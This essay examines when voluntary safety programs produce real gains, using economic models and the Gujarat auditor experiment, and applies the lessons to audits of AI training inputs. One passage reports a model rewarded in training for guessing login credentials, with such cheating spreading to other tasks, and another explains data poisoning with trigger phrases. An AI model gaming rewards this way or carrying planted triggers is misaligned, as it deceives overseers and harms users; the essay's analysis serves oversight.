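# When voluntary safety programs work without a mandate, and what this means for audits of AI training data

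## Voluntary safety programs and audits of AI training inputs

A voluntary safety program is a set of safety practices that firms agree to follow though no law requires them to join. Governments have sponsored such programs since the mid-1980s, mostly to reduce pollution. Trade associations and standards bodies run others that deal with chemical accidents or workplace injuries. Coglianese and Nash (2016) estimate in *Motivating Without Mandates* that governments run perhaps 200 such environmental programs in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union.

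AI companies now make promises of the same sort about their models. They could also promise audits of the text, human ratings and practice tasks that their models learn from. Outsiders see little of this material, so whether such audits happen and continue depends largely on the companies. Older industries have the longest record of how such promises turn out, but the results are mixed and most come from factories.

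The opposite of a voluntary program is a mandate: a legal duty to take part, with a public body able to punish refusal. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between a private promise and a mandate. In rough order of outside pressure:

- One firm's own pledge. The firm writes the rule and can rewrite it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, the AI developer Anthropic commits to test its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish what it finds.
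- A trade association's code. Members accept common practices, as US chemical companies did under Responsible Care, and the association can in principle expel a member that ignores them.
- A government-sponsored pledge. In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, measured against 1988. The reward was public recognition. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is a pledge of this kind.
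- A condition set by buyers or insurers. Refusal is legal but costs the firm a contract or its coverage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules for AI, and argue that insurers need audit results before they can price the risk.
- A mandate. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training datasets, and the EU AI Act requires a similar summary for general-purpose models, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe.

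The boundary between voluntary and mandatory programs is not always clear. Some Dutch environmental agreements were voluntary to sign but legally binding afterwards. Before the EPA invited companies to join 33/50, it had announced plans to regulate most of the same chemicals, so those that joined did so under a regulatory threat, the prospect that a law will follow if voluntary effort fails. A single company can also have several kinds of commitment at once. Anthropic, for example, has its own scaling policy alongside a compliance framework for the Californian and European rules.

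### What counts as a real gain

A program "sticks" when firms stay in it, do the work it calls for, and cause less harm than they would have without it. Participation is easy to count, but the reduction in harm is harder to measure because nobody can observe how much harm the firms would have caused without the program.

Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes three baselines that an evaluator might use. The easiest is a reference year, such as comparing emissions of 60 tons in 1995 with 100 tons in 1988. Sponsors like this baseline because almost any improvement since the reference year looks like success. A stricter baseline is business as usual, an estimate of what 1995 emissions would have been without the program, given that prices, technology and other laws were also changing. This is the proper test for a real gain. The most demanding baseline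 is the policy that might have been adopted instead, such as a regulation. That comparison matters when a voluntary program is the reason that no law was passed.

Coglianese and Nash treat a program's effectiveness as the number of firms that take part multiplied by how much the average participant changes. The EPA's flagship program, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Even a large improvement at each of them would barely have shown in national pollution figures. Programs that offer members the most also tend to set the stiffest entry requirements, and so attract the fewest firms, a trade-off researchers call the participation paradox.

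A voluntary program can help its members manage their reputations without improving outcomes, even as membership and reports continue. Coglianese and Nash describe a US Department of Energy greenhouse gas registry whose participants could choose what to report, so they reported reductions while their emissions rose. Coglianese and Nash also cite the EPA's Performance Track, which recognized its members as environmental leaders. The agency's inspector general found that some of them had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector.

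None of this has to involve lying. One study of 33/50 found that firms had made most of the credited cuts before the program started, which suggests that they joined to collect recognition for work already done. The cuts were real, and the program had not caused them. (Other studies of 33/50 did find an effect, one of them a fall of about 28 percent in toxic releases over the first three years, so the dispute is about how much credit the program deserves.)

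Voluntary programs often produce too little information for anyone to judge whether they work. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require monitoring at all. Without such data, evaluators tend to cite "soft effects" such as better relations between business and government. These effects may be worth having, but we can't assume that they reduce harm.

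### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

The obvious way to judge a program is to compare firms that joined with firms that did not. This goes wrong because firms choose whether to join, and the firms that choose to join were different to begin with. An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose some factories join a safety program and others stay out, and that injuries per 100 workers per year run as follows:

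| | Before the program | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that joined | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Factories that stayed out | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Members have 4 injuries per 100 workers and non-members have 9, so the program could truthfully advertise that members have fewer than half as many injuries. But a gap of four already existed before the program began. That earlier gap is the selection effect, the difference due to which firms join. The treatment effect is the difference the program itself makes. Injuries fell by one per 100 workers at non-member factories, so if members would have improved by the same amount anyway, the program prevented one injury per 100 workers. That is a worthwhile reduction, but it is a fifth of what the advertisement would imply.

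Selection can also make a successful program look ineffective. If the joiners had started at 12 injuries and fallen to 10, they would look worse than the non-members at 9, though the program would have prevented as many injuries as before. This can happen because bad performers sometimes have the most to gain from certification. Mexico's Clean Industry Program, which gave certified plants two years free of inspections, tended to attract larger and dirtier plants that regulators had already fined.

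This arithmetic assumes that the program caused the drop in injuries. A factory may join because it has already ordered safer machines, in which case its injuries would have fallen by two anyway and the program had no effect. Harrison describes an old argument among evaluators of energy-saving programs over whether this bias overstates or understates a program's effect. A program that pays for new investment may draw in firms that would otherwise have done less than their neighbors, so a simple comparison understates its effect. Programs that offer only recognition, as most modern pledges do, are most likely to attract firms that have already paid for the improvements, and the comparison then overstates the effect.

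With enough data, researchers can distinguish reasonably well between a voluntary program making workplaces safer and safer workplaces choosing to join. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work. It found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. It then matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek certification, compared how injuries changed in each group, and estimated that certification itself cut injury and illness cases by 20 percent. Both findings are useful to a buyer choosing a safe supplier, since the buyer doesn't need to know why a certified workplace is safer, but only the 20 percent reduction is relevant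 to whether the program is worth having.

There is much less data in AI for judging whether a voluntary program works. There are few leading developers, and it is hard to trace a harm to a particular batch of training data, let alone count such harms each year.

### What a model learns from, and what an audit could check

Training inputs are everything an AI model learns from. A large language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models produced. Later stages turn this predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and pay people to choose the better of two responses. They also give it practice tasks,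 such as fixing a program or operating a computer, and use a scoring rule to determine which attempts to reinforce. Conversations with users can also be training inputs.

The practice tasks are easy to overlook because they do not look like "data". While training Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks were accidentally rewarding the model for guessing login credentials, and that related cheating had spread to tasks the model had not been trained on. The company then checked every task in that part of the training mix and removed the faulty ones from future training runs. An inspector who read only the pretraining documents would have missed the problem.

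An audit of training inputs checks a developer's claims about them, such as where they came from and what the developer removed. Four claims matter most here.

An audit of training data depends heavily on a complete record of the data's provenance, meaning where the data came from, who changed it and on what terms the developer may use it. The Data and Trust Alliance, a business group, has proposed eight standard fields for such a record, including source, legal rights, method of generation and lineage, according to NAIAC's *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024), the proceedings of a US government advisory committee. Shen and colleagues point out that testing whether a developer used the data it disclosed is much easier than testing whether it disclosed all the data it used, because an auditor who does not know what is missing does not know what to test for. Brundage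 and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the broader difficulty of confirming that a company has shown its auditor every relevant system, training run and internal process.

A developer may claim that it obtained its training data lawfully, which covers copyright, licenses, privacy and the consent of the people whose data it is. Anthropic says that its web crawler follows robots.txt, the file in which a website states whether crawlers may collect its pages, and that it does not access password-protected pages. The evidence for such claims is in contracts and crawler logs, and an auditor cannot find out by questioning a finished model whether the people in its training data consented.

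A developer may claim that it removed illegal or dangerous material from its training data. Child sexual abuse images are the clearest illegal case, and detailed instructions for making weapons are a common dangerous one. Developers usually filter with classifiers, programs that label each document, and all classifiers make mistakes. An auditor could draw a random sample of the documents that passed the filter and estimate, with a margin of error, what share is still illegal or dangerous. This estimate would be useful, but it would not show that all such material was removed.

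Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of harmful material in training data, for example to make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. An outsider might put pages on the web for crawlers to collect, or an employee might alter a dataset. Ordinary bad data gets in by accident and is often easy to recognize, whereas a competent attacker writes text that passes the filter. Random sampling works poorly against an attacker who needs to get only a few documents through.

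Completeness and freedom from planted material are both claims that something is absent, and they are likely to be the hardest to confirm.

### Who does the checking

A developer's own staff can do an internal check. They know the systems and can open any file, and Anthropic's search through its practice tasks shows that they sometimes find and report embarrassing things. But they also work for a company that wants to release its model on time. The alternative is third-party verification, which means checking by someone who is neither the firm nor its trade association. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off: people inside the company have conflicts of interest, while people outside it have poor access to information. The paper defines a third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system,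 which could arguably include a separate department of the same company. The stricter definition is more useful for judging whether a voluntary program is honest.

A trade-association review falls between the two. The reviewers do not work for the firm, but the firm's fees help fund the association, and every member benefits from good news about the industry. Harrison compares firms and associations that evaluate their own programs to students who write and grade their own exams. That seems right as a default, but there are exceptions. Chile's negotiated environmental agreements relied on trade associations for monitoring. Researchers judged the agreements a success and credited clear targets and deadlines, sanctions for members that fell short, and a fairly strong regulator in the background.

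Even an independent auditor may check only whether a policy or system exists. Under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, an outside body certifies that a facility has a management system with the required parts, not that it pollutes less. An auditor of training inputs could likewise confirm that a developer has a filtering policy without sampling the filtered data.

Deeper checks cost more and expose more, and developers can still decline most of them. The evidence has to show why members of some programs kept doing the expensive, mostly invisible work after the publicity faded, while members of others kept only the credential. It also has to show whether anything would hold an AI company to that work once it had agreed to open its training records.

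## What economic theory predicts about joining, shirking and free riding

Economists treat the choice between doing a program's work and keeping only its credential as a matter of what the work costs a firm and what the firm gets back. A short model covers much of the argument. Take a firm that already belongs to a voluntary safety program and has to decide whether to do what the program calls for. It does the work when

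v + G/n + qF ≥ c

- c is the cost of the work to the firm.
- v is the private benefit, meaning what the firm gains from the safety measure itself, whether or not anyone else sees it. A chemical plant that stops leaking solvent has more solvent left to sell.
- G is the benefit that one firm's work brings to the whole industry, usually as a better reputation or lighter regulation. All n firms share it equally, so the firm that did the work gets only G/n.
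- q is the chance that someone catches a firm that skips the work, and F is the penalty it then pays. Their product, qF, is the expected penalty, which a firm avoids by doing the work.

Suppose the work costs a firm $10 million and produces a private benefit of $4 million, plus an industry-wide benefit of $30 million shared equally among six firms. There is no penalty for shirking. A firm that does the work gets back $4 million + $30 million/6 = $9 million. That is $1 million less than it spends, so it shirks, even though the work would bring the industry as a whole $34 million. The other five firms face the same costs and benefits, so they shirk too. If all six had done the work, each would have received $34 million for the $10 million it spent.

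If an auditor has a one-in-five chance of catching a shirker, a modest penalty of 5 closes the gap, because the expected penalty is 1. But in an industry of 60 firms, each firm's share of the 30 falls to 0.5 and the gap widens to 5.5. The penalty must then be 27.5, almost three times the cost of the work.

| Number of firms | Private benefit | What the firm gets back without a penalty | Penalty needed if q = 0.2 |
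|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 60 | 4 | 4.5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | none |
| 60 | 10 | 10.5 | none |

In the last two rows, the private benefit is at least as large as the cost, so the firm does the work out of self-interest, regardless of how many competitors it has or how rarely anyone checks. Such a firm might well have done the same work without a program, so the political scientists Potoski and Prakash count work done for private benefit alone as business as usual in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*.

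### Large firms and small groups

Free riding means enjoying the good reputation or light regulation that others' efforts bring, without making the effort. A firm can free ride by never joining a program, or by joining and not doing the work, which is shirking (economists call it moral hazard). The 60-firm row shows why both get worse as an industry grows.

The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about groups in general in 1965. He held that large groups need sanctions, but that in a small group one or two members may care so much about the shared benefit that they contribute more than their share to get it. The model gives the same result if firms differ in size. Suppose each firm's share of G equals its share of the industry. If G is 30, the private benefit is 4 and the cost is 10, any firm with at least 20 percent of the industry does the work without a penalty, because its share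 of G is worth at least 6. This holds even if the rest of the industry is a hundred tiny firms.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* gives the chemical company Du Pont as an example of a firm with so much at stake in its industry's reputation that it benefits from joining a voluntary program whatever other firms do. A firm's stake depends only partly on its size. A company with a famous brand, such as Clorox, has more to lose from a bad industry reputation than an obscure supplier has. General Electric made a lot of chemicals, but it had less to lose because few people thought of it as a chemical company.

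A large firm's effort makes its own plants safer, but not those of small firms. If an accident at a small plant would hurt everyone, the large firm has a reason to go further, and King and Lenox suggest it might even give laggards useful technology. They also note that tests of Olson's theory have given conflicting results.

### When a law is waiting

The benefit that firms share is often the avoidance of a new law. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) explains why the threat of regulation can lead some firms to make a real effort while others do nothing.

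Their simplest example has two identical factories. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100, and a factory that cuts its emissions loses the square of the cut, so cutting 2 units costs it $4. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 to 16. If the firms don't get there themselves, it will impose a tax of $4 per unit. Under the tax each firm would cut 2 units and pay $32 on the remaining 8, which leaves it with $64. If both volunteer, they share the cut. If only one volunteers, it has to make the whole cut of 4 units. The profits are as follows, with the first firm's listed first:

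| | Second firm takes part | Second firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First firm takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| First firm stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

A firm does better by staying out if the other takes part ($100 versus $96), but by taking part if the other stays out ($84 versus $64). So one firm does all the work, and the industry meets the target. That firm would rather swap places with the other, but it loses money if it simply stops.

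The same formula works for larger groups. With ten such factories and a target of 80 units, the stable outcome is that four factories participate and cut 5 units each, while the other six free ride. The four earn $75 each. If one of them left, the remaining three would have to cut almost 7 units each. They would be better off under the tax, so the agreement would collapse and all ten factories would pay it. A fifth participant would leave, because the other four would still meet the target. Dawson and Segerson prove that, in general, the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax.

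In the first model, a firm in a big industry got back only a tiny share of what its effort achieved. Here each participant is decisive, because if it withdraws, every firm is taxed, including itself. Dawson and Segerson mention German agreements on energy and Norwegian agreements on packaging waste as cases where firms volunteered under threat of a tax.

The number of firms the agreement needs also depends on the kind of law threatened. If the regulator threatened only to make every factory cut 2 units, with no tax, each firm would still earn $96 under the law. No firm would accept a bigger cut to prevent that, so the agreement would need all ten. A harsher threat can therefore support a program with more free riders. But free riding makes the same total cut more expensive. Four factories cutting 5 units each lose $100 of profit between them, whereas ten cutting 2 units each lose $40.

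The result depends on strong assumptions: the firms are identical and get no private benefit from cutting emissions, the regulator can measure total emissions, and the tax is certain to follow if the firms fail. The last assumption is probably the most fragile. In the two-firm example, a lone volunteer earns $84, while a firm that gambles on the tax never arriving earns $100 if it is right and $64 if it is wrong. Gambling earns more on average when the chance of the tax is below about 44 percent. Participants also have to comply after joining. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, complain that theorists had not dealt rigorously with the obvious need to enforce voluntary agreements, or with the cost of doing so.

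In Dawson and Segerson's model, the regulator sets the target, so free riding doesn't reduce the total effort. In other models, the industry chooses how much to do. Dawson and Segerson describe one, published by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett in 2000, in which every firm invests too little. In *Green Clubs* (2013), Potoski and Prakash place that work in what they call the preemption perspective, in which firms set up programs to prevent regulation. A program does this by persuading people that someone is already dealing with the problem. The industry then needs to do only enough to quiet the demand for a law, and that could be much less than the law would have required. Potoski and Prakash point out that preemption can't explain every voluntary program, because campaign groups that distrust companies also set them up.

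### Why weak performers join

Joining has a value, m, apart from anything the work achieves, because a member can put the program's name on its website and mention it in court or to a regulator. Shirking and honest members both get m, so it does not appear in the condition for doing the work and does not by itself produce any effort. But firms that plan to shirk will join whenever m is greater than the expected penalty. If nobody checks, any positive m is enough for them to join.

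This leads to adverse selection, in which weak performers join a program because membership hides their weakness. King and Lenox call such a program a "smoke screen". Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common code makes the firms look alike. It also provides a kind of insurance, since a company that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice. King and Lenox compare this adverse selection to the "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones and so will pay only an average price, which drives the good cars off the market.

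A smoke screen can even reduce the amount of real work. In the six-firm example, the firm gets back 9 for a cost of 10. But if, before the program existed, customers and campaigners could see roughly which firms were careful, and their approval was worth another 2, the firm would have got back 11 and done the work. If every firm now displays the same badge and nobody can tell them apart, the firm loses that 2 and stops. This is why King and Lenox thought it possible, before looking at any data, that members would improve more slowly than non-members.

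Weak performers also have an innocent reason to join, because they have the most to learn and their first improvements are usually the cheapest. A program with many heavily polluting plants among its members could therefore be teaching them something or sheltering them.

A voluntary program also has trouble punishing its members. A member that faces a fine larger than the value of its membership can resign, so F cannot be much greater than m. The threat of losing membership is enough only if membership is worth at least 5 in the six-firm example and at least 27.5 in the 60-firm example. King and Lenox also mention that antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors in a trade association can impose on each other.

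### Programs as clubs

If the value of membership limits the penalty, it matters what makes membership valuable. Potoski and Prakash explain this with the economic theory of clubs. A club good, such as an uncrowded toll bridge, can be withheld from people who don't pay, but one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A program's good reputation is a club good because only members can use it, and one member's use doesn't diminish it for the rest. Most of what members pay for it is the expense of following the program's rules.

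Potoski and Prakash divide the rules into standards, which set out what members must do, and "swords", which enforce the standards through outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. A program needs both, because strict standards invite shirking if they aren't enforced, and members who fully comply with weak standards still do very little. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programs worldwide, found large differences in how effective the rules were. Some programs had strong standards that members could ignore because monitoring was so weak, and others had standards too weak to justify the programs' claims.

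Stricter standards do not always make a club better. They make its name worth more to each member, but they also shrink the membership (the participation paradox). A larger membership makes the name better known, but once everyone belongs, membership no longer distinguishes anybody. *Green Clubs* (Van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) presents a formal model of this tension between crowding, which dilutes the reputation, and free riding on the environmental benefit. One practical response is to offer several grades. LEED, the American rating scheme for green buildings, awards plain certification, silver, gold and platinum, so builders can choose how much to spend.

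Both outsiders and firms also need to be able to trust the sponsor. Outsiders may worry that a sponsor will earn a reputation for strictness and then quietly relax the rules, because reputations change slowly. Firms may worry that it will tighten the rules after they have spent money on joining and can't easily leave. Potoski and Prakash describe ways for sponsors to limit their own power to change the rules. For example, the International Organization for Standardization changes a standard only with approval from two-thirds of the members that helped develop it and three-quarters of all voting members.

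Even a well-designed club fails if nobody rewards its members. Potoski and Prakash cite an experiment by Hainmueller and Hiscox in which women were more likely to buy clothes when told that the maker belonged to a program to reduce water pollution. The same information had no effect on men, or on shoppers in outlet stores. A firm that sells mainly to indifferent customers gains little from the club's name and would lose little if expelled.

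### Audits that make firms go quiet

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, show that raising q, the chance of catching a shirker, can backfire when firms choose what to disclose. They define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad news, so that the company looks better than it is, even if everything it publishes is true.

In their model, a firm has two projects, each of which may succeed or fail, and the manager may not know the results yet. The manager can stay silent but can't lie. A campaign group investigates any firm that reports one success and says nothing about its other project, and it punishes the firm if it can prove the manager was hiding a failure. It doesn't punish failure itself, and it leaves silent firms alone.

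Suppose a manager knows that one of the firm's two projects succeeded and the other failed, and investors value a success at 1 and a failure at 0. Investors value the firm at 1 if the manager reports both results, but at more than 1 if the manager reports only the success, because they think the other project might have succeeded too. With no penalty for withholding the failure, the manager always reports only the success.

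If the expected penalty is large enough to rule out reporting only the good result, the manager must report both results or neither, and the choice depends on how investors interpret silence. If projects succeed 80 percent of the time and managers know a given result only half the time, investors attribute much of the silence to ignorance and value the two unreported projects at about 1.3 in total. That is more than the projects would be valued at if both results were reported, so the manager stays silent, and the audit threat has suppressed true good news without bringing out the bad. If managers know the result 90 percent of the time, investors suspect that a silent manager is hiding something and value the two projects at only about 0.6, so the manager reports both. In general, with a large enough penalty, a firm with a mixed record reports everything if its chance of success is below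 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the manager knows a given result, and reports nothing if its chance of success is above that level.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, heavier penalties always reduce greenwash, but they silence firms with good reputations and poor internal information while making firms with bad reputations and good internal information more open. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that record-keeping and outside audits work best together, since a firm known to keep good records can't plausibly plead ignorance. Managers in the model have no reason to set up such records voluntarily, because good records make silence look worse. The model leaves out the ordinary uses of good records, such as finding problems early. Provenance records for training data should, in much the same way, make it harder for a developer to stay silent and plead ignorance.

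### The case for doing without formal sanctions

Many sociologists, and some economists, think this reasoning underrates informal pressure. King and Lenox set out their argument before testing it. Executives in the same industry meet often and care what their peers think of them. A chief executive whose company comes last in a closed meeting of competitors feels that pressure even without a fine. Repeated contact can also change what managers regard as normal, so that they come to want a safe plant for its own sake. Meetings also spread know-how, as when an engineer learns how a competitor fixed a leaking valve and uses the same fix at her own plant.

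The model can include all of these effects, and in the six-firm example the gap they need to close is only 1. Competitors understand each other's plants far better than an outside inspector does, so they might notice a shirker 80 percent of the time, and embarrassment worth 1.25 would then be enough. Shared know-how that lowers the cost from 10 to 9 would also close the gap, as would a change in professional norms that made managers value the work at 5 instead of 4. Know-how and norms also last after public attention has moved on.

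Formal penalties may also be the wrong remedy. Potoski and Prakash note that some firms break a program's rules because they lack the skill or information to follow them, especially small suppliers that joined because a large customer told them to. A fine doesn't give these firms the skill or information they need. The United Nations Global Compact, a corporate responsibility program, was set up as a learning network for a similar reason.

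I expect this to work in a small, technical industry whose members meet often and face problems they would be glad to solve anyway.

In an industry of 60 firms the gap is 5.5, and embarrassment has to be much stronger to close it. Embarrassment also requires that someone know who the laggards are, so it needs a high q, just as a fine does. Competitors may not want to expose a laggard publicly, since the scandal would hurt all of them.

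King and Lenox note that many of the best-known successes of informal self-regulation involve fisheries and forests, where the people who make the rules suffer directly if the fish or the trees run out. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect with publicity as well as with cleaner plants. In their data, members of Responsible Care, which had no formal sanctions at the time, improved no faster than non-members. They suggest that effective sanctions need "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be fair and close enough to the facts to know who is shirking.

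### Paying the auditors of AI companies

Outside auditors can shirk too. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which auditors decide how thoroughly to check AI companies.

The companies are racing to bring a new AI capability to market. In the paper's main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60 percent risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If two rivals both work safely, the prize is worth 1 and each can expect 0.5. If only one skips the safety work, it wins the race and can expect 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, while its rival gets nothing. If both skip it, each can expect 0.3. These figures leave out the cost of the safety work, which is small next to the prize. Each company does better by skipping the work whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither skipped it. Companies in this race would therefore break a bare promise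 to develop AI safely.

A good auditor can change that. In the example, it catches 60 percent of unsafe companies and slows them down, which makes safe work the better choice. But a good auditor loses 1 per company, while a lazy auditor catches nobody and breaks even. The government cannot tell them apart, and paying both the same flat fee still leaves lazy auditing more profitable.

Paying auditors a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch fails because companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. They do the safety work when the auditor is good, so a good auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1. Auditors learn to be lazy, and the companies go back to skipping the safety work.

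Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor 1.2 in advance and taking the money back if evidence later shows the auditor missed something. A good auditor whose companies behave well keeps the payment and ends up with 0.2 after costs, while a lazy one loses the payment and ends up with 0. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing. The scheme is slow to start in a market where companies misbehave regardless of who audits them, because even a good auditor misses some of them and usually loses its payment. Adding bounties made the results worse.

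The scheme relies on a government that requires every AI company to have an auditor and discovers enough missed violations to take payments back. If audits were voluntary, a company that wanted to cut corners could decline a good auditor and hire a lazy one. The main results also assume 50 AI companies. When Bova et al. modeled a market concentrated in about 10, the benefit of paying auditors shrank, which matters because AI has only a few leading developers.

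### The sizes of v, q and F

We cannot tell from theory alone which row of the first table an industry is in. Costs are the easiest part to find out. Potoski and Prakash report that setting up an environmental management system under ISO 14001 and having an outsider audit it initially cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, plus staff time every year after that.

Private benefit is harder to estimate. A firm may not know what a safety measure is worth to it until it has tried it, and a firm that already knows the measure is worthwhile has probably adopted it before anyone asks it to join a program. The penalty for shirking is often a guess too, because it is mostly lost reputation, and nobody learns how much customers or regulators care until a program exposes a member.

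The chance of catching a shirker may be the hardest of the three to estimate from a program's own records. Auditors may find few violations because good auditing deters firms from shirking, or because they don't look. To find out which, inspectors with no stake in the first result have to check the same firms again.

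## Field experiments on auditors and factory safety

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat ran an experiment on how to choose and pay auditors, and sent independent inspectors to check the auditors' work. A lottery decided which factories got a new audit system. The lottery removes most of the selection effect because the two groups of factories should be alike on average at the start.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of an experiment run with the state's pollution regulator over the audit years 2009 and 2010. Under a system created by a court in 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to submit an outside audit every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gas, and sent the readings to the plant and the regulator.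 The plant chose and paid the auditor.

Under the rules, an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure. But the regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought they were inaccurate, and industry sued to have the audit requirement thrown out, complaining that the regulator never followed up.

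### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Low prices suggested that many audits were not done in full. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but most were textile factories, where the researchers estimated that a full audit cost roughly $800. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300.

An auditor who charges $480 for $800 of work must either lose money on the client or leave some of the work out. Leaving it out is easy if the auditor and the plant have already agreed what the report will contain. An honest auditor can't match the price, so competition tends to drive out the auditors who take samples. A low fee is therefore a warning sign, though it doesn't prove that a particular audit is false. A regulator or customer who knows what the listed tests would cost can look for it without visiting the plant.

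### The reformed audits

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The lottery assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About $480 | $900 |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Unannounced, for a random 20 percent of readings |
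| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Their colleges never audited plants of this class. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

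Toward the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges visit some of the plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. These visits showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Ordinary auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, and that 73 percent were in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Rechecks found that 59 percent of plants were over the limit and only 19 percent were in that band. The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to hide a very low reading from the regulator, so many auditors probably wrote down a figure just under the limit without measuring anything.

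Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings in ordinary audits were false passes, in which the auditor reported a reading as within the standard when it was really above it. The new system cut false passes by 80 percent, but its auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit (39 percent, against 14 percent in the rechecks).

The same audit firms reported differently under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to pass at a plant in the new system than at a plant that had hired the firm directly.

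### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary around their average.) Among plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, averaged 191 milligrams per liter against a limit of 30. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per liter, which is large but would leave the average plant far over the limit.

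Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest fifth or so of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern fairly well. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10 percent of the time. At more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time. Truthful audits raised the chance of getting caught (q in the earlier model) for every plant in the new system. But the penalty (F) was large only for the worst polluters, so the others had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

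The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because those plants had long records of violations and their other readings were high too. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

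### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and some of the changes would probably fail alone. For instance, even if auditors were paid from a central pool, a plant that picked its own auditor could still choose a lenient one.

Higher pay alone seems the least likely explanation for the improvement. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been inventing readings would spend about $520 more per audit to measure properly, while the new system paid only about $420 more. Without rechecks, the auditor would still make more money by inventing readings.

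The evidence for the accuracy bonus is better. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, in the new system but not in the old one. But the bonus was too small to be the only reason auditors reported more accurately. By the same estimates, an auditor in the top half for accuracy kept about $530 after paying for the measurements, while one who invented every reading and landed in the bottom quarter kept $700. Fear of losing certification, or of getting no more work under the scheme, probably provided the rest of the incentive. The rechecks made that fear realistic. Tentative evidence suggests they also had an effect of their own, since auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a recheck at one of their plants.

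Unlike the bounties that Bova et al. modeled for AI auditors, the bonus also rewarded auditors who truthfully reported that a plant was clean.

### The law behind the audits

The audits were compulsory, and the regulator had a record of enforcement. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what makes auditors truthful, but it can't show that truthful audits would last or reduce pollution if plants could refuse them.

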